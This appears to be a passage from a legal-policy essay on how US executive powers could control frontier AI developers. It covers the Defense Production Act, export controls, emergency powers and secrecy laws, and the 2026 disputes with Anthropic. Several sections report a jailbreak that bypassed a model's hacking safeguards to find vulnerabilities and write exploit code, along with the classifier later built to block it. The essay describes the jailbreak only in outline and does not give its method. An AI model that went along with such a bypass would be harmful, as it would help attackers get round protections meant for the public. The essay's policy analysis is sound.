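The cloud company has little reason to contest the order. The government pays the company's usual prices, and all 100,000 chips now earn money, up from 90,000. Another section of the Act protects a company from damages for failures that result from obeying an order, so the customers who lost their chips would find it hard to recover anything from the cloud company. These customers are not parties to the order and may know about it only if the company tells them.

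A company that uses a data centre only for its own models can argue that it supplies no such service. SpaceXAI could not easily argue this about Colossus 1, because it rents that site to Anthropic. If a company has rented out only part of its capacity, the regulation requires it to accept rated orders up to the amount or share that it sold in the past two years.

The order in this example would only inconvenience a leading developer. If the chips were H100s, 60,000 of them would equal about 5% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. To stop a frontier training run, the executive would need to claim several hundred thousand chips, probably from more than one company, and state what national defence purpose required so many. An order that large would be hard to hide and would give the developer that lost the chips a much better case in court.

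### Supplying a model without usage limits

Rozenshtein wrote his analysis the day after Hegseth's threat, when it was unclear what the Pentagon would order. He distinguished between two demands it could make of Anthropic, which were to supply the existing Claude without its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, or to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safeguards against such uses.

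Both demands depend partly on whether the Act can make a company supply something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had wanted to force companies to make unfamiliar products, it should have said so clearly in the law, and it did not. The regulation's exception for items a company does not supply gives his argument some support, as does the major questions doctrine, under which courts are reluctant to find vast powers in vague statutes.

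The government would argue that the demand for Claude without contractual limits is a demand for the same product, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it does not offer Claude to anyone without them.

The government could rely on either its priority power or its allocation power. If it used priority, Anthropic could point out that the Pentagon was refusing the company's regularly established terms, which is a ground for rejecting an order until Commerce says otherwise. If it used allocation, the government could cite the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and argue that removing the limits is such a condition. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had earlier studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither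 side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees, but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

That advantage may be smaller than it looks. Allocation exists to share out things in short supply, and Commerce's stated policy is to use it only when priority orders cannot meet defence needs or would badly disrupt normal supply. Claude was not scarce in this sense, because the Pentagon was already using it and other developers were willing to sell models on the Pentagon's terms. The government could correctly reply that the allocation clause has no general scarcity requirement, and could add that Commerce can change its policy. A court would then have to decide whether a power over the distribution of goods also covers a dispute about contract wording.

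Winning would have brought the department only a modest practical gain, because Anthropic had no means of enforcing its limits. An order would have given the department legal permission for the disputed uses and set a precedent for other suppliers, but Claude would still have refused any task its training led it to refuse.

### Retraining a model without its safeguards

An order to retrain Claude would have addressed those refusals, but it would have had a weaker legal basis. A model with different weights and behaviour looks much more like a new product than the same model under a new contract does. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and that retraining is a form of development. Rozenshtein doubts that judges would accept this reading, because they are suspicious of broad powers drawn from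 general words.

He compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders they need to do their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, saying the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government later got into the disputed phones by other means and dropped its cases, so no appeals court decided whether the Act allows such orders.

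The government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did in the Apple case, because the All Writs Act only fills gaps in procedure, whereas Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents give orders to industry. But Apple objected to being ordered to build something that defeated the purpose of its own product, and Anthropic could make the same objection to an order to change its safeguards. Judges may hesitate to let the president make a company redesign its product, even if they accept that he may buy it.

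Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, an order to remove the model's refusals to help with mass surveillance would compel the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court held in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The Court has not decided whether it covers training a model.

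Even if the government won in court, it would still depend on the company's engineers, and outsiders would struggle to tell careful work from half-hearted work until they tested the model.

### The threat as leverage

Bullock expected that if Hegseth had issued a formal order, Anthropic would have complied under protest and immediately asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. The criminal penalties make open refusal too risky while the law is unsettled, so the government initially gets what it asked for, even if it later loses in court.

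The government may not need to issue an order. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get their way in talks because the power might be available, and Rozenshtein suggests that the legal uncertainty could itself have been the point. Anthropic's refusal two days after the threat shows that this doesn't always work. Anthropic had more money than most companies, and the Pentagon's position was obviously contradictory, since Hegseth was preparing to declare the company a supply-chain risk while an order under the Act would have rested on the claim that the military could not do without its technology. Hegseth chose the blacklist, and no judge had to rule on the two demands.

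### Earlier and milder uses

The government had already applied the Act to AI. The reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order relied on the power to collect information under Title VII, and they included reporting who held a model's weights and how the holders protected them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

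Republicans had attacked even these duties as overreach, although the duties did not tell any company what to build or whom to serve. Rozenshtein notes that the precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. The precedent offers much less support for compelled supply, since a duty to describe a model is very different from a duty to hand it over or change it.

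Title VII also lets companies cooperate with the government and each other under voluntary agreements, with some protection from antitrust law. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, Trump authorised Hegseth in June 2026 to use this section to tackle munitions shortages during the Iran war. AI developers might one day use such an agreement to share security information or coordinate safety tests.

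A proposal from Vanderbilt University would use the Act to create a public cloud, meaning computing capacity run for the public instead of for shareholders. The government could fund machines under Title III and use priority ratings to move its chip orders ahead of those from large technology firms. Universities and small companies might then get computing time that they cannot afford today. The legal steps would be much the same for a military cluster, and other buyers would wait longer for chips in either case. The benefit to the public would depend on who could use the machines, which the Act leaves to the executive unless Congress sets conditions.

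### How long the powers last

Congress must periodically renew the Act's main powers, which gives it a regular opportunity to change them. The 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The latest renewal, a clause in a stopgap spending bill, lasts only 72 days. It moved the end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 and changed nothing else in the Act. The clause appeared in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of 2 August, and the same wording is in the text that the House took up on 1 September, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

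Congress had a more thorough reform available. U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7688* (2026), the DPA Modernization Act, has sponsors from both parties, who introduced it on 25 February, one day after Hegseth's threat, though its drafters must have begun work earlier. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, as Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* records. In June its lead sponsor, Representative Davidson of Ohio, also offered a version as an addition to the annual defence bill. That text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would change several things that matter for AI:

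- An order under Title I would have to be "necessary" for national defence, because the text deletes "or appropriate".
- The president could control the general distribution of a material only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and normally for no more than a year.
- The maximum fine under Title I would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.
- The government could not use Title III to build up a holding of 15% or more in a company.
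- The president could waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies.

The bill's emergency requirement would not have helped Anthropic, because it applies to control over a whole market. The government could still send a compulsory order to one developer in ordinary times. The power to waive regulations could make that developer's position worse, since a president who counted AI among the critical technologies could set aside the grounds for refusal in section 700.13. The bill would do more to restrain rationing across the economy than to protect a single company that the executive wants to command.

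Congress had not settled the matter when it returned after the November elections. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists three options before 11 December: a large year-end package, another short extension, or a mixture of the two. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the future of the defence bill, which carried the 2019 renewal, uncertain and politically complicated, with Democrats about to take over both chambers.

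If Congress misses the date, Titles I and III and most of Title VII lapse. The section on voluntary agreements and the protection from damages for companies that obeyed an order both continue. The Act also preserves contracts and other obligations made under it before the lapse, so a cloud company that accepted a 30-day rated order on 10 December would probably have to complete it.

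## Export controls used to shut off a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department decide what American companies may send abroad. Unlike the Defense Production Act, which needs renewal every few years, ECRA has no end date. Until 2026, officials applied it in AI almost entirely to chips. On 12 June 2026, Commerce applied it to two of Anthropic's models and told the company to stop providing them to foreigners. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it stopped providing the models to everyone.

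### From letter to compliance

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations under ECRA. The regulations cover physical goods and "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item.

Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. If an American firm shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its Seattle office, the deemed-export rule treats that as an export to Canada. The rule covers any release of controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person", meaning anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from this rule because it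 worried about the effect on American business.

BIS normally decides what needs a licence by publishing a rule. With an is-informed letter, it tells a single company, confidentially, that a named item now needs one. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The procedure is short:

1. Officials conclude that an export poses an unacceptable risk, and Commerce sends the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that this does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026).
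2. The company must stop the transfers that the letter covers. The requirement can bind it immediately.
3. It can apply for a licence through BIS's online portal, citing the letter.
4. The restriction lasts until BIS grants a licence or sends another letter that changes or cancels the first.

A company that sells access to an AI model answers millions of requests a day and has to block every one it cannot clear for export, whereas a company selling machine tools can usually hold a shipment while it waits for clearance.

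### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The Miami Herald, citing a person close to the company, reported that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Anthropic itself said only that the government had helped test the safeguards.

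Amazon's complaint to the treasury secretary was based on work by the company's own researchers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly made the complaint himself. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers' technique had led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Commerce's letter, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to send either model abroad, transfer it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person in the United States, including any on Anthropic's own staff. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* has the fullest summary. Lutnick cited a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technology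 and a regulation on the risk that foreign military intelligence might use an item. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and left its older ones running, although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans. The letter took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, when serving a foreign national by mistake could be a crime. An American address or bank card does not prove citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software, so a coding tool at a Chicago bank might pass on questions from an Indian engineer with a work visa.

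Government officials have said that Anthropic refused to act before the letter was sent. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, who said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model. He said the company refused, even though the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the matter.

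Anthropic gave its version the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the national security concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), a source familiar with the company said officials had not mentioned a national security threat before they set the 90-minute deadline. These accounts could both be true if Anthropic refused before the deadline passed because it thought the evidence was weak.

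Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Researchers from Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the order is harder to explain, unless officials wanted a model this capable to meet an even higher standard.

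On 26 June Lutnick eased the controls by allowing organisations on a list attached to his letter to use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For four days, a cabinet member chose which organisations could use one of the most capable models in the world. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

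Besides a new classifier, the government came away with promises from Anthropic of expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a significant share of its computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation and Anthropic proposed others itself, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much resulted from the ban. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick listed a commitment to work with the government on "releases" among the signs of progress.

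### The case for a fast brake

On 12 June the government had a report that users could bypass the safeguards on a three-day-old model. The underlying model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. If the bypass had worked broadly, each further day of public access could have helped attackers. Testing the claim properly would take longer than stopping the service, and the stop could be reversed.

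McGuire saw the episode as a belated recognition that such models need regulation. He called export controls a powerful tool for deciding who gets a technology, but he also called the administration's approach reactive and "fairly chaotic".

Later evidence weakens the case for such a broad order. Anthropic reran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. This is a company's test of its own product, but more than 80 security executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the ban. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. The government has published no evidence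 against this. If the experts are right, an attacker who lost Fable on 12 June could have switched to another model that evening.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask whether it had tested all models against the same standard, what would satisfy it that access could resume, and who would decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) reproduces their letter. A developer cannot tell from Lutnick's two letters which jailbreak would get its own model banned.

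Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) argues that this would be a failure even if the technical case was sound. Critics of a permanent review agency fear that industry would capture it, but Rasser points out that in June one company's unvalidated claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. He wants Congress to create an agency with its own legal powers and a choice of milder remedies. He seems right about the remedies. A pause of a few days while CAISI ran tests would have dealt with most of the risk that officials could plausibly have seen on 12 June, and the remaining two weeks are much harder to justify from anything they have said in public.

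### Is using a model an export?

Export law applies to a model only if the model leaves the country or someone "releases" its technology to a foreign person. Giving a foreign person the weights would almost certainly count as a release, so the order's legal basis was strongest where it covered foreign Anthropic employees who handle the weights. Rozenshtein notes that these employees may include the researchers who could have fixed the fault.

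Customers' access is different because they send a question and get text back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, since it does not reveal the technology itself. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

Commerce could respond that a chatbot's answers count as a release because they allow distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of distillation therefore probably does not make a chatbot's answers a release either.

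Rozenshtein also suggests that a single answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, because it is information that someone needs in order to use controlled software. This would support an order to block certain answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, however, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. The letter also named the models rather than their outputs.

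The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the ban poorly. The regulation on military intelligence concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the ban also covered Canadians. ECRA's section on emerging technology describes an interagency and public notice process, and the House members asked whether Commerce had followed it. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, found the legal basis at least plausible on its face. The Harvard essay, written after the letter was published, calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", which is a better description when the power is used to control who a company's customers are.

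### How little a court may review

A company that objects to a federal decision normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). That law makes agencies give notice and invite comments before they issue most rules, and it lets judges strike down decisions that are arbitrary or go beyond a statute. But ECRA, at section 4821 of title 50 in the text on govinfo, exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from most of the APA, including its provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The export law of 1979 already had the same exclusion, as Justia's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) records.

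Anthropic could not, therefore, have used the APA to make Lutnick explain why he banned Fable and left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone. The exclusion does leave some openings:

- A company can still bring constitutional claims, for example that officials punished it for its speech or denied it due process.
- It can argue that ECRA does not cover the use of a hosted model at all, so that the order was not a function "under this subchapter". Without the APA, judges usually ask for a clear breach of the statute, which is hard to show when the law is unsettled.
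- It can ask for a hearing before Commerce imposes a civil penalty, which the exclusion does not affect. To reach that stage it would first have to defy the order and risk prosecution.

A retaliation claim like the one Anthropic won in San Francisco would have had some evidence behind it. Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. But Lutnick signed the order, and a judge would want evidence of his motive.

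No court ruled on the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal software firm that used Anthropic's models, sued in Washington on 23 June to cancel it. The firm dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Even a fast lawsuit would have done little to shorten the controls. If Anthropic had sued on the evening of 12 June and the judge had taken 17 days, as Judge Lin did in March, it would have won an injunction on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the controls.

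### A penalty for not cooperating

Officials soon spoke of the June order as a warning. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary pathway in Order 14409. McGuire had already concluded that the June shutdown made the pathway mandatory in practice.

Emil Michael went further in October. By then he was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, and responsible for the government's relations with developers. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* carried his interview on 19 October. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were, and compared them with past limits on exporting encryption. He added that the executive branch had many other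 tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) also reports his account of what happened in June, in which Anthropic refused to pull a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

Michael does not run BIS, and Commerce would have to sign any new letter, but his statement matters because it changes the purpose of the power. The test under ECRA is whether an item would threaten national security in foreign hands. A company's refusal to repair a known fault can be relevant to that test, so the events of June, as he describes them, arguably fit the law. But declining to show officials a model before release does not make the model more dangerous. A letter sent for that reason would use a trade power to enforce a scheme that the president himself called voluntary, and Michael's statement would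 be useful evidence for the company that received it.

Few developers would want to test this. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fable was still offline, so OpenAI had a recent example of what might follow a refusal, whether or not anyone mentioned it.

According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Michael promised on 4 November that the task force would set out all the laws that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two". He said that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that could kill the industry.

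### Chips and rented machines

Chip licences work more slowly than a letter about a model, but officials can use them to influence where companies build data centres without ordering anyone to build. Suppose a cloud company plans two sites of 100,000 advanced chips each, one in Texas and one in a Gulf state. It needs no export licence for Texas. For the Gulf site, Commerce could license 30,000 chips on the condition that only approved customers use them, and delay the rest. The company would probably send the other 70,000 to a site at home or in a country that Washington favours.

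The Biden administration tried to do this through a published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports country by country and put model weights on the control list. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation. With published caps, a company knows in advance what it can have. Where licences are still required but no cap exists, the outcome depends more on officials' judgement of each case, so a company has more reason to stay on good terms with them.

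Export controls have little force inside the United States. Commerce cannot use an export licence to take chips out of Anthropic's site at New Carlisle. Enforcement abroad has also been uneven. McGuire complained in June that Canadians could not use Fable while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China.

Renting is the largest gap in export controls. A foreign company that cannot buy a controlled chip may be able to rent time on one in someone else's data centre, because export rules have not traditionally treated remote use as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover it. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer will train a model for a foreign military or a weapons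 programme.

Lutnick's June letter is hard to reconcile with the general rule. If a foreigner who sends a question to Fable has received an export, then a foreigner who rents the chips it runs on has arguably received one too. Commerce has not claimed this, but if it did and a court agreed, it could cut off a foreign customer's rented computing by private letter. Other customers would probably be harmed less than in June, because cloud companies know their large buyers through contracts, although they may not know the nationality of every engineer who logs in.

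## Emergency powers, secrecy orders and the taking of facilities

In June the Commerce Department shut off two models with a letter but took no action against the buildings Anthropic rents. Other laws let officials take over a plant, close a communications line or redirect electricity. Congress wrote them with munitions factories, telephone wires and foreign bank accounts in mind, so a president who wanted to take over a data centre would have to show that it resembles one of these.

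Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined several of these powers for the Institute for Law & AI in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They thought the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) was a promising way to regulate AI, and that section 706 of the Communications Act was unlikely to be used. The table adds section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, two plant-seizure laws, and eminent domain, the state's power to take property for public use.

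| Law | Trigger | What the executive may take or order | Compensation | Duration | Past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over an unusual threat, at least substantially from abroad | Block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest | None specified for a freeze | One year, renewable | Main basis for 65 of 71 emergencies declared after 1976 |
| Section 706(c), radio | Proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | Close, use or control radio stations and some devices | Just compensation for use or control | As long as the president sees fit | Order on radio stations, December 1941 |
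| Section 706(d), wire | Proclaimed state or threat of war involving the US | Close, use or control wire facilities | Same as for radio | Until six months after the war or threat ends, at most | Cited in a Second World War order |
| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | President finds that national security needs prompt delivery of goods Congress has authorised for the forces | Order the goods; take the facility if the owner fails to supply them | Fair price or rental | No fixed limit | A 1940 predecessor supported wartime plant seizures |
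| Industrial mobilisation, 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War, or imminent war | Order products; take the plant if the owner refuses | Fair price or rental | No fixed limit | A 1916 predecessor, used on the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in 1918 |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War, or an electricity emergency | Order generation, delivery and connections | Reasonable terms, set by the government if the parties disagree | 90 days, renewable, if the order conflicts with environmental law | 21 orders in 1977–2024, then 61 in two years |
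| Eminent domain | A statute authorising the acquisition | Property, or its temporary use | Just compensation | Permanent, or for a set term | The Army's use of an Omaha laundry, 1942–46 |

### Foreign customers and communication lines

IEEPA gives the president little power over a data centre that an American company owns and uses for American customers, but more when the customers are foreign. Bullock and colleagues suggest that he could require developers to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad. IEEPA would suit this better than the export law that Commerce used in June, because it covers transactions with foreigners, so nobody would have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

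But IEEPA exempts personal communications and "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on those exemptions when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A developer could argue that a chatbot's text is also informational material, and Bullock and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the exemption covers model weights sent overseas. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in February 2026, when it held that presidents cannot use it to impose tariffs. Even where the Act applies, it mostly lets the executive freeze property. The president can take ownership only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners he finds were involved.

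Section 706 appears as section 606 in Title 47 of the U.S. Code. Its radio clause covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation within a wide band of frequencies, which Bullock and colleagues note could describe most computers. But the device must also be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress gave the clause its present form in 1951 to deal with equipment that might help an enemy navigate, and AI chips would be of no use for that.

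Bullock and colleagues also wrote that no president had ever used the radio power. That is probably wrong, since the notes to the Code list an order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations. Six months earlier, while the country was still at peace, the Department of Justice (1941) had advised that the president could take over stations.

The wire clause suits a data centre better. Customers' requests arrive by cable, and the Act's definition of wire communication includes facilities and services incidental to transmission. The government could argue that this covers a site's network equipment but would struggle to argue that it covers the chips. Even so, closing the network connection would be enough to end the live service. President Franklin Roosevelt cited the clause in an order during the Second World War. A president could use it again only after proclaiming a state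 or threat of war involving the United States.

### Taking the plant

The wartime mobilisation law is section 4882 of U.S. Code's *Title 10*, which Congress renumbered from section 2538 with effect from January 2022. The Selective Service Act's clause, in U.S. Code's *Title 50*, works in much the same way. Officials place an order that the supplier must put ahead of others, and if the supplier refuses, officials may take possession of its facility. A company that fills the order keeps its building. Wilful refusal can bring up to three years in prison under either law, so officials might rarely have to carry out a seizure.

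Both laws concern physical goods. The Selective Service clause covers "articles or materials", and section 4882 covers "products or materials" and plants that can make arms or necessary military supplies. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, lists services separately. An order for a month of computing, which is a service, therefore fits the two older laws badly. An order for a finished model is easier to defend, since the Pentagon buys software as a supply and a company can deliver a copy on a drive.

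The Selective Service clause also requires the president to notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session before placing an order worth more than $25 million. At $30,000 a chip, $25 million would buy about 830 chips, so almost any order that mattered to a frontier developer would have to wait. The clause lets either chamber veto the order. A president might ignore such a vote, because in 1983 the Supreme Court barred Congress from blocking executive action in this way, but he would still have to give notice and wait. Section 4882 has no waiting period, so a president in a hurry would prefer it if he could credibly say that war was imminent.

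The executive can take any kind of property by eminent domain, but only if Congress authorises the acquisition and funds it, and a large AI site costs billions of dollars. Once Congress has done so, the government can gain title on the day it files a declaration of taking and deposits its own estimate of the value. It can also take property temporarily, as in 1942, when the Army condemned the Kimball Laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years. A similar order would let the government use a data centre's machines for the length of a war without owning them, though none of these laws would make the site's engineers stay.

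### Control through electricity

In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, used Section 202(c) to let grid operators order data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators. The first order ran from 24 to 27 January, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page for Texas. Another, for the PJM grid in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, ran from 26 to 31 January.

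The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-07* allowed Duke Energy to call on the generators in its Carolinas territory only as a last resort, just before or during the stage at which a utility starts cutting off customers. The order exempted hospitals, military sites and water plants, and required Duke to send the department, within a day, a list of any generators it used. It expired after four days. Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power as winter storm threatens* reports that nobody in the PJM and Texas grids had to switch on a generator.

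These orders had a good public purpose, and they gave officials no say over chips or models. *Title 16* of the U.S. Code authorises orders to generate, deliver and transmit electricity, and does not mention ordering a customer to stop using it. A data centre with its own power station is more exposed to such orders. Suppose a site needs 900 megawatts and generates 500 itself. If the secretary orders it to send 300 to the grid and nobody replaces them, a third of its machines lose power. The company could contest the order by arguing that it is not a utility. The department's rule, reproduced in the eCFR, applies section 202(c) to any "entity" that owns generation, but defines a private entity as a "corporation (utility)".

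How broadly officials can define an "emergency" is now in dispute. In January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency, based partly on demand from AI. That May, a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered its owner to keep it available. He has since kept several other old plants open in the same way. According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the Department of Energy issued 21 orders under section 202(c) between 1977 and 2024, all for short crises such as storms and floods, and 61 in the two years since.

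On 11 September 2026 a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel threw out an order keeping Michigan's Campbell coal plant open. The opinion, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), recounts that state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure after years of planning. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the emergency power a "narrow, last-resort backstop", as quoted in Sowetan's *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). The department said that its orders had prevented blackouts and that Campbell had supplied more than 650 megawatts every day during the winter storms. That supports running the plant in a storm, but it does not explain an order issued in May. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026) predicts that judges will now decide for themselves whether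 an emergency is genuine.

The Campbell plant is still open. Within hours of the ruling, Wright ordered another coal plant, in Washington State, to stay open, and in November he issued a seventh order for Campbell. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that Campbell's owner has spent more than $300 million to keep the plant running. Each order lasts 90 days, and the court took nearly 16 months to reject one. A data centre's owner could win the same argument and still spend more than a year under renewed orders.

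### Powers that hide research

An executive can also gain control of AI by deciding who may know how it works. The usual tool is classification, which rests mainly on executive orders. President Obama's 2009 order limits it to information that the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. Under that order, officials cannot classify a better training method just because an OpenAI researcher discovers one at the company's expense, but they can if the Pentagon paid for the work under a classified contract. Joint projects make it harder to tell which information the order covers, and after June Anthropic promised to have staff work beside government testers.

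Invention secrecy orders also apply to private work. Under a 1951 law, defence agencies can review patent applications, and if one concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. An order lasts a year and is renewable, and the inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 are in force. In 1978 the office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and withdrew it within weeks, after a public outcry. An order could cover a new chip design or training method, but only if the inventor applies for a patent, and AI developers can keep their best methods as trade secrets instead.

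The Atomic Energy Act treats data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for energy as "restricted" from the moment they exist, whoever produces them and without any contract or patent application. Lawyers call such information born secret. If a model produced a usable warhead design, the government could claim that the output was restricted data, even if nobody at the company had ever seen classified material. It is much less certain that the government could also claim the weights, because nobody can read a design in them. The Act does not cover AI research in general, and Bullock and colleagues thought its use for AI oversight "somewhat unlikely" without new legislation.

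Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose the Act as a precedent for a law that would classify dangerous AI research. They cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who persuaded colleagues in 1940 to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, who had measured graphite's properties wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Secrecy can therefore slow a dangerous rival, though these scientists imposed it on themselves.

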